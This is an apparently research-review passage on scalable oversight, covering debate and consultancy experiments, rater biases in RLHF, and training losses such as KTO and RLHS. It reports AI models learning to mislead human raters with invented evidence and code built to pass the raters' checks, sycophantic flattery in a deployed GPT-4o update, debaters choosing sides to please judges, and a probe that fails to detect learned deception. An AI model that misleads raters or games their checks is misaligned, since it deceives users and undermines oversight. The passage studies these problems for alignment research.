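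The search results could also have been misleading. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, all in specialist fields, and a layperson might have misread the relevant pages even without seeing its answer. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for those 12 would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, but separating that bias from the questions' difficulty would require a large group to do the same research without seeing the AI's answer.

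The study included ten people who used only web search, and they were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points among people who saw GPT-4's answers without research questions. Anyone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Seeing those answers seems to have moved both weaker and stronger researchers closer to that score. The two best people in the web-search group beat all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers.

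Recchia and colleagues warn that judges can defer to a model's answer without seeing it, because they may guess what it would be. If a debate judge thinks a model is right 75% of the time and guesses which side its answer would support, the guess adds 1.1 to that side's log-odds. Such a prior is reasonable, but it counts against the honest debater whenever the model is wrong.

### What the reanalysis of an earlier success showed

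In contrast to these disappointing results, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people who could question an unreliable model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants credited tactics such as cross-examination.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a different pattern on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

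A person who defers to a model only when they don't know the answer can be more accurate than either would be alone, even if they never catch a mistake by questioning the model. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, which makes them right 47.5% of the time. If they defer instead of guessing, a model that is right 60% of the time, independently of what the person knows, raises their accuracy to 72%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points. The benefit shrinks as models improve because the person helps only on questions the model would get wrong.

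The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. People probably ask more about harder questions, which would also make long conversations less accurate. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full and accuracy wasn't related to the length of the conversation.

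### How the baseline decides the comparison

An experiment's conclusion about debate depends heavily on how often the consultant argues for the right answer. Michael and colleagues had their consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time so that consultancy and debate would start from the same 50% chance, which also let them examine dishonest advice directly. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges in 40% of cases. Given the judges' overall accuracy of 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer.

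A judge who always defers is right 50% of the time in this design and 75% of the time in Recchia and colleagues' studies. The next table shows how the accuracy of consultancy would change with the share of correct consultants, if judges kept trusting correct and incorrect consultants at the same rates as in the experiments.

| Consultant is right | Judge always defers | COVID-19 judges | Michael and colleagues' judges |
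|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 85% |

Debate reached 70% accuracy in the COVID-19 study and 84% in the study by Michael and colleagues. It would therefore stop outperforming consultancy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time in the COVID-19 study and 86% in the other. Judges who knew how reliable the consultant was would probably also defer more, which would bring their results closer to those in the second column.

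The judges in these experiments were similarly skilled. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary study, participants were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right and 38% of those it got wrong. For the COVID-19 consultants, the figures were 84% and 37%. Both groups accepted most true answers and most false ones, so their accuracy depended largely on the AI's.

Recchia and colleagues know of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which a protocol beat open consultancy, and they recommend open consultancy as a baseline. Their studies compared it only with simple forms of help, so the results don't show that multi-round debate would fail.

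With a baseline model that is usually right, researchers can test whether a protocol gives users better answers than they would get by trusting the model. Using a consultant with an assigned side as the baseline shows what happens when the AI argues for a falsehood. Assigning the side at random also lets researchers compare true and false arguments on similar questions, which they need to do to work out which strategy training would reward.

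### Which strategy would earn more reward

The true side won 70% of the COVID-19 debates, and won about equally often with mainstream and sceptical judges. A debater that had to argue always for the truth or always for the falsehood would therefore choose the truth. Judges also believed consultants more often when they argued for the truth (84%) than for the falsehood (63%). Honesty would be the better strategy in both protocols by the test of the small game.

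Judges kept their first answer in 74% of the debates, so a debater that could tell what that answer was and always defended it would have won slightly more often than one that always defended the truth. The two strategies differ only when the judge starts out wrong, and in those debates the false side won 55% of the time. If both debaters could choose their answers, both might endorse the judge's mistake, as they do in feature debate when the judge has a shifted prior.

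The same incentive appears in consultancy. When judges started out wrong, they believed 81% of consultants who endorsed the mistake and 75% of those who corrected it. Raters' preferences can produce the same sycophancy in RLHF, and the debate figures don't suggest that adding an opponent removes it. But both gaps could be due to chance. The 55% comes from about 165 debates, and its margin of error extends below 50%.

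The debaters in the COVID-19 study also followed a prompt and weren't trained against these judges, so better arguments for either side could exist. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges who questioned GPT-4 were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), because it was bad at deceiving them. With skilled human consultants, judges were right more often when the consultant argued for the right answer. This difference shows how much a consultant can gain from learning to deceive, and training for persuasion could teach a model the same skill.

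Michael and colleagues expected more skilled debaters to help judges reach the truth, because in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. But in 29% of those debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, even though the judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand. More skilled debaters could become better at exploiting such intuitions as well as at using evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their human debaters might have missed dishonest strategies that would win in equilibrium.

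Recchia and colleagues' studies provide less evidence about incentives. The model's wrong answers were unintentional, and they occurred on different questions from its right ones, so we can't compare the rewards for a true and a false answer to the same question. Participants moved further towards right answers than wrong ones, which would favour accuracy if training rewarded the model for being believed. But the wrong answers also gained credibility when participants checked them, so rewarding the model after the check would have reinforced those mistakes more strongly than rewarding it before.

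Fabien Roger's original 2024 definition of open consultancy includes training the consultant to be believed. Recchia and colleagues omitted this training and agree that including it would make the baseline harder to beat. A consultant trained this way could still choose the true answer most of the time, then use the trust it earned to defend false answers the rest of the time.

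## Evidence from trained and deployed models

In the experiments on rhetoric, researchers told the debaters how to argue. These experiments can show that a judge has a weakness, but not whether a system rewarded by the judge would find it. Testing that requires training a system and seeing what it learns.

Comparing a model before and after training shows only which way the model changed. To show that debate training reached an equilibrium, researchers would also need evidence that neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. For example, they could train a new opponent to beat the finished debater and find that it fails. In RLHF with a fixed reward model, they would need evidence that no other policy scores higher once the KL penalty is included.

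### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning and then asked people to check the models' work. A version of Llama-2-7B answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

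Wen and colleagues used automated rewards during training instead of having people rate the outputs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, they first observed people checking code and found that those people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

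After training, 35 freelancers judged the story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
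|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

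The changes in approval and error rates suggest that training raised acceptance of the model's false answers more than its true ones, rather than making all its answers more persuasive. By this reference's own calculation, which assumes that half the story answers were right both before and after training, the Chatbot Arena reward model raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 17 points and of right answers by only 2. With the other reward model, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points and acceptance of right answers fell by about 10.

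The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Training had changed the models' outputs in ways that made the raters' usual checks fail. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The programs became more tangled, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was easier to read and raters could find its mistake.

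Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect their model's misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that a model learns from its reward.

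### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious flaw in the training code for the story experiments. The code cut the text that the policy received to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), while the average story has about 5,000. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86–88% of the examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story.

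A policy that can't tell which answer is right can't reliably argue for the truth, so it can increase its reward only by making its argument sound better. The story experiments therefore don't show that misleading people earns more reward than being honest when the policy can do either.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. They also gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the story for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed near 50% but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or its reasoning seems to explain why accuracy stopped falling.

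The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either. Raters often see only part of a model's work, as in the theory by Lang and colleagues. But a developer would normally let the policy read the text it has to answer questions about.

This criticism does not undermine the human results. Wen and colleagues' raters could look things up in the story, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. Arguments the model had learned by training against a reward model with no access to the story also persuaded people who had it. The criticism does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF leads to this result.

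The evidence on both sides has important gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they can't tell whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read.

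In the two story experiments, the policy became more persuasive when it lacked the information to be accurate, and more accurate when it had that information. These results show the direction in which the policy moved, but neither experiment shows an equilibrium. In the rerun of the original setup, the policy ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. This is weak evidence of a stable strategy, because the model had already answered B in 88.5% of cases before reinforcement learning began.

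### An update that users liked

A case from a released product offers fewer measurements, but the feedback came from ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

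Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer, while user feedback scores the agreeing answer 1.0 higher. The weighted total favours agreement once user feedback has more than a third of the weight. Several small changes that each look harmless could together cross that threshold.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. If users prefer answers that agree with them, they'll reward those answers in training and prefer them again in a trial, so this kind of trial can't reveal the bias.

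OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It changed several things at once and published no measurements of sycophancy, so its account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The episode does fit the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages. The evidence concerns users rather than hired raters, a distinction Chandna and colleagues stress. They accept that training on user feedback has created misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on hired raters' judgements.

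OpenAI's update made the model more likely to agree with users, and the company withdrew it within days. The episode does not show how sycophantic the model would have become with further training on the same signals.

### Raters under shared strain

Stressful working conditions may also give hired raters a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that such conditions could change which answers raters prefer, and proposes looking for unusually intense emotional validation in a model's replies as one sign of this.

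Suppose raters under strain choose the more emotional of two equally good answers 70% of the time, and other raters choose it 50% of the time. If 40% of the ratings come from people under strain, the emotional answer wins 58% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.3. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove this gap, and checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal it, because the strain could push them all in the same direction.

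Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no audit results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who rank model answers. Their paper therefore offers a way to look for this bias but doesn't show that it exists in any model's training data.

### Training a prover and an estimator

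Early work found that optimising debaters to persuade a judge made the judge more accurate (Khan et al., 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*), and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a similar benefit from training. In both studies, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, so better debaters could help by finding better evidence. Debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can read the text too, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out.

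In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate, in which the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator assigns each a probability. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and questions about long stories. In place of a human judge, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

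The estimator was trained in every round to match the judge's answers. Every fifth round, the prover was also updated, with rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. Training ran for up to 100 rounds.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had barely changed. Larger versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also did not improve steadily, and the largest took four days to run 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

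Guan and Hou's measurements don't support the claim in their abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses". A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have moved away from its starting policy and earned more reward. The smallest prover was updated once every five rounds, so it had at most 20 updates in which to learn.

A policy may stop changing because it has reached an equilibrium or because its training signal is too weak to learn from. The flat KL divergence and poor rewards point to a weak signal. Freezing the estimator could help distinguish the two, by testing whether a longer or better training run produces a prover that earns more reward. Guan and Hou propose using a frozen estimator in future work.

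A paper on training prover-estimator debate argues that the training failure it reports reveals a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn. It also acknowledges that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and there was no specific test for hidden flaws. The experiment shows that prover-estimator debate can be hard to train, but it can't show whether successful training would produce honest debaters or ones that exploit the judge.

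### Choosing a side to please the judge

Models can adapt to a judge even without debate training. Carro and colleagues measured the views of four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They then described a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

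The researchers didn't train the models, so the experiment can't show which part of earlier training caused this behaviour. It does show that a model may already use a sycophantic strategy before debate training starts. Debate training could then strengthen or weaken that strategy, depending on how often it wins.

Catering to the described judge probably didn't help in this experiment, because that judge was fictional. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. The models won more often when they defended their own views, which Carro and colleagues interpret as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

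The debaters may also have won more often when defending their own views because the judge mostly shared those views, even if their arguments were no better. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, regardless of which models were arguing, so its own opinion may have decided many of them. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 rated arguments that went against a model's own views as clearer and more relevant. This suggests that the models didn't win by arguing better, although GPT-5 may have had biases of its own.

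### When a critic improves the reward

Training can reward honesty only if the judge's verdicts usually favour correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures how much a critic improves those verdicts when the debaters and judge are language models. A proposer answers a programming or logic problem, and the critic then agrees or disagrees. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

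The study scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge had checked the answer for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
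| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, although the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often in debate than in consultancy. In training, a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for producing it.

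The gains for the other two judges were not statistically significant. Their critics were no better than the judges at recognising mistakes. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its claims instead of testing them.

The study only tested verdicts and didn't use them for training, so the critics couldn't learn which objections their judges would accept without checking. Training could make critics better at finding real mistakes, or it could teach them to make convincing false objections. It rewards false objections less when the judge checks them.

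### Language models as stand-ins for people

The judges in these recent experiments were language models, except for the people in Wen and colleagues' study and ChatGPT's users. A debater trained against a language-model judge learns to exploit that model's weaknesses, which may differ from a person's.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe tests for these weaknesses. A judge compares two answers, then compares them again after the researchers have added something irrelevant, such as a fake citation. Since a judge may also change its mind when it sees an identical prompt twice, they calculate

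bias = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

If a fake citation changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 4%, the estimated bias is the difference, 8 percentage points. It counts as a bias only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 5 points.

One study tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Swapping the order of the two answers hardly changed the verdicts of the language models from 2026, but it did change the verdicts of all eight typed decision models. Current language-model judges may therefore not have the position bias that earlier studies found, but developers who switch to cheaper judges could bring it back.

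People and language models share some biases. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting sway both. But language models prefer longer answers more than people do, and manipulation seemed to sway AI judges more than human ones in the detective-story experiment. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o and the human judges had similar accuracy but made different mistakes.

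An experiment with an AI judge can exaggerate or understate the danger to people. People may be less impressed than the judge by a policy that learns to write longer answers because the judge likes them, but they may well believe references that a policy learns to invent. The experiment would miss a strategy that depends on a human weakness the AI judge lacks, such as fatigue.

A strong bias in the judge doesn't have to favour falsehood. Lukassen and colleagues found that when they rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. A policy trained against this judge would probably learn to avoid emotional language. It could do so in both true and false answers, and once every answer had a neutral tone, the bias might reduce the judge's accuracy very little.

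Wen and colleagues' programming experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether strategies a model learns from a stand-in for human raters also work on people. The stand-in was a pair of simple tests rather than a language model. Its verdicts correlated with the human raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49). The stand-in therefore predicted people's mistakes fairly well, and the model trained to pass those tests also misled people more often.

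Even if a stand-in for human judges correlates highly with people, the two may not agree on a trained policy's answers, because training can lead the policy to unusual answers on which they differ. Researchers can check by showing people the trained model's answers, as Wen and colleagues did. Guan and Hou's prover had barely changed during training, so there was little for people to evaluate.

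## Fitting the training method to the rater, or the rater to the method

Developers who expect raters to make consistent errors can design a training method that assumes those errors, or change how people give feedback. Some researchers have recently drawn on prospect theory to design training losses (the quantities that training minimises). Others have trained the raters, reworded the question, or asked for ratings only after showing raters the outcome.

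### How KTO values an answer

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single answers instead of comparisons. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The method first measures how far training has changed the probability of an output y:

r = ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

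Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. If training has doubled the output's probability, r is 0.69. KTO then subtracts a reference point z, which is the average of r over the policy's own outputs, or in other words the KL divergence from the reference model. An S-shaped function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), turns the difference into a value:

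desirable output: v = λ_D × σ(b × (r − z))

undesirable output: v = λ_U × σ(b × (z − r))

Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for each output's label. This pushes desirable outputs above the reference point z and undesirable ones below it. A policy gains little by making many outputs more likely at once, because z rises too.

With b = 0.1, a common setting, and a weight of 1, a desirable output has a value of 0.5 at the reference point, 0.73 at 10 above it and 0.99 at 50 above it. The curve is nearly flat at 50, so an output there has less than 3% as much influence on training as one at the reference point. The curve is also nearly flat far below the reference point, so a desirable label has little effect in KTO when the output is very unlikely under the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, but warn that it can also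 discard accurate examples that are hard to learn.

Prospect theory uses the person's own reference point, but KTO computes one from the model. Sampling from the policy is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the output for another prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Nobody asks raters what quality of answer they expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that people's own reference points would also be biased, towards outputs they have recently judged, but they don't show that this bias matches the one in KTO's estimate. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts the approach to control tasks with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour, and also computes the reference point from the policy.

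The weights λ_D and λ_U replace loss aversion, but both default to 1, which means no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. Tversky and Kahneman, by contrast, estimated that people weigh losses 2.25 times as much as gains. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave undesirable outputs twice the weight of desirable ones, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 47.0% on a maths test and from 52.6% to 30.5% on a set of reasoning tasks. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and that weighting undesirable outputs more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

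KTO also leaves out probability weighting and replaces the 1992 value curve with σ, which is easier to optimise. The loss therefore contains none of the four numbers that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices.

### Do common losses already assume a biased rater?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that earlier methods succeeded partly because their losses already reflect human biases. They call a loss "human-aware" if it compares each output's implied reward r, with some scaling, to a reference point and applies a value function that never decreases to the difference. They prove that this definition covers the losses of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a reward model, and PPO, the traditional reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

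In DPO, the rejected answer supplies the reference point, and the value function is ln σ(t). A step of 1 below the reference point lowers the value by 0.62, while a step of 1 above it raises the value by only 0.38. This resembles loss aversion, but DPO's curve gets steeper as losses grow, whereas prospect theory's gets flatter.

The proof is about the mathematical form of the loss function, and the definition is loose enough to include value functions with no loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. The DPO loss also follows from the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters have consistent values and err only at random, so we can't infer from the loss function which kind of rater gave the feedback.

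In experiments, KTO scored 53.5% on the maths test, compared with 40.0% for DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut its reasoning score from 52.6% to 6.1%. In a separate test, people preferred KTO's answers to existing ones from the dataset in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1%. When GPT-4 judged, the gap between KTO and DPO was only about 5 points.

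Human approval could rise because the answers are better or because they suit people's biases more closely. The maths results don't have this ambiguity, since the answers are right or wrong. They show that the shape of the loss can help a model learn, but not that it matches how people judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one people apply to text.

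### Adding distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers a model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores it to explain why online training, which keeps drawing new answers from the current policy, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers.

In the account of Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, an outcome is the change in how likely the policy makes a piece of text, and people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Training would best serve people's perceived utility if it drew examples according to these distorted probabilities, and online sampling comes closer to this than offline data does. They also prove that clipping, which limits the size of updates in PPO and a simpler variant called GRPO, is a special case of sampling with such distortions.

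Their method makes two changes to an existing loss:

- Syncing: every few steps, the reference model becomes a copy of the policy from the previous step.
- Clipping: before calculating the loss, the method limits each token's probability ratio, π/π_ref, to between 0.22 and 4.48. A token that has become six times as likely therefore has no further influence on that update.

On instruction-following, online training gave Llama-3-8B win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and the offline version of GRPO ran more than six times as fast as the online one. In mathematics, a smaller model normally did worse when it collected new answers 64 times less often, but with the changes it reached 59.3%, the same as with full online training.

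These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that it works by matching human perception. Most of the improvement on instruction-following came from syncing, but clipping is the part that represents distorted probabilities. The researchers chose the clipping range because it performed well, and they assumed that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of money gambles. A reward model scored the instruction data and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so these experiments didn't measure any rater's perception. The gains in mathematics, where a program checked the answers, are also hard to attribute to human perception. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh suggest that perception might still matter because the model reasons in human language. A simpler possible explanation is that both changes keep the updates under control, which was the original purpose of clipping.

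### What a perfect fit would recover

Even if a training loss matched human valuation exactly, developers would still have to decide what to do with it. In the earlier example, plan S gives a certain 5, while plan R gives 10 with 99% probability and −150 with 1%. A rater who rejects an answer recommending R may agree with these figures but overweight the rare disaster. Alternatively, the rater may take the 1% at face value but believe the disaster would really be worse than −490, the point at which R's average falls below 5.

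Two raters can give the same label even if one would stand by it on reflection and the other might not. No loss can distinguish them from that label alone. A developer who knew a rater's distortion could work backwards from the label to the underlying values, as Lang and colleagues do with raters' beliefs about what they can't see. KTO instead maximises the value assigned by its model of the rater. If that model includes a distortion, making it more accurate makes the policy better at producing outputs the distortion favours.

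KTO may also amplify a bias that most raters share. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider a case where most raters prefer one of two answers. They convert each comparison into a desirable and an undesirable label with equal weights, and prove that every KTO update makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the minority's. They present this as an advantage over DPO, which can end up giving the minority's answer more often if the reference model strongly favours it.

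It is an advantage only when the majority is right. In the earlier example, 62% of raters preferred an answer that agreed with a user's false belief, and the base policy agreed 30% of the time. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so at an optimisation strength of 2 it stops at about 54% agreement. The KTO update in the proof gets smaller far from the reference point but never reverses, so with enough training the policy would approach 100% agreement.

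### Teaching raters to follow the algorithm's rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) keep the training method's assumptions and try to change the raters to fit them. Their raters compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a grid world. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

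Suppose a vehicle is ten moves from its destination and loses a point with each move. One path goes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Another goes three moves the wrong way but collects a one-point coin, so it scores −2. A rater who adds up the points within each path should prefer the second, but a rater who considers regret, meaning how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones, should prefer the first. The second path leaves the vehicle 13 moves from its destination instead of 7, so it ends up 5 points worse overall. RLHF usually assumes that raters add up the points, but earlier work found that people's choices fit regret better.

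The researchers tried to move raters towards one rule or the other. They taught everyone the scoring system first, so the raters differed only in how they turned points into preferences.

| Change | Target rule | Raters (changed, control) | Significant shift towards the rule? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's score | Total points | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show each path's score | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
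| Train raters | Total points | 10, 10 | Yes | No |
| Train raters | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Total points | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Total points | 9, 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9, 9 | No | Yes |

Developers couldn't normally show scores, because doing so requires knowing the true reward. The last column comes from comparing performance curves by eye, without a statistical test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret and then learning the new rules tired people out. The control group was also fairly close to the regret rule already.

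The small rewording changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total points and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In a follow-up game with random teleportation, neither of two rewordings significantly shifted raters towards its target rule, and one moved them towards the wrong rule.

Training raters to follow a rule more closely doesn't always make their feedback more useful. Raters trained to count total points followed that rule more closely, but the reward model learned from their choices performed worse than one learned from the control group's. The study also sets aside irrationality and risk aversion, so it doesn't test whether training can remove a cognitive bias. Its results on wording suggest that the question itself could introduce bias. Everyone who rates for a project usually sees the same question, so a slanted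 one could shift all their answers in the same direction.

### Rating the outcome instead of the promise

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when the rater gives feedback. A user who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how well it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) therefore shows the rater a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

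The main test is a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products while the customer can't. Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the assistant claims that one does, the customer may give it a high rating before discovering the lie. If the customer rates the assistant after learning the truth, the honest answer gets a higher rating than the false one.

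A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the training feedback. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's true utility fell below zero. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained assistants in ten shopping scenarios, half with each version. People rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Buyers could return the item, and the study used returns to measure regret.

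| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost the same, so a trial that collected only those would not have shown the difference, much as OpenAI's user trial did not show the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update. The benefit was smaller on a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

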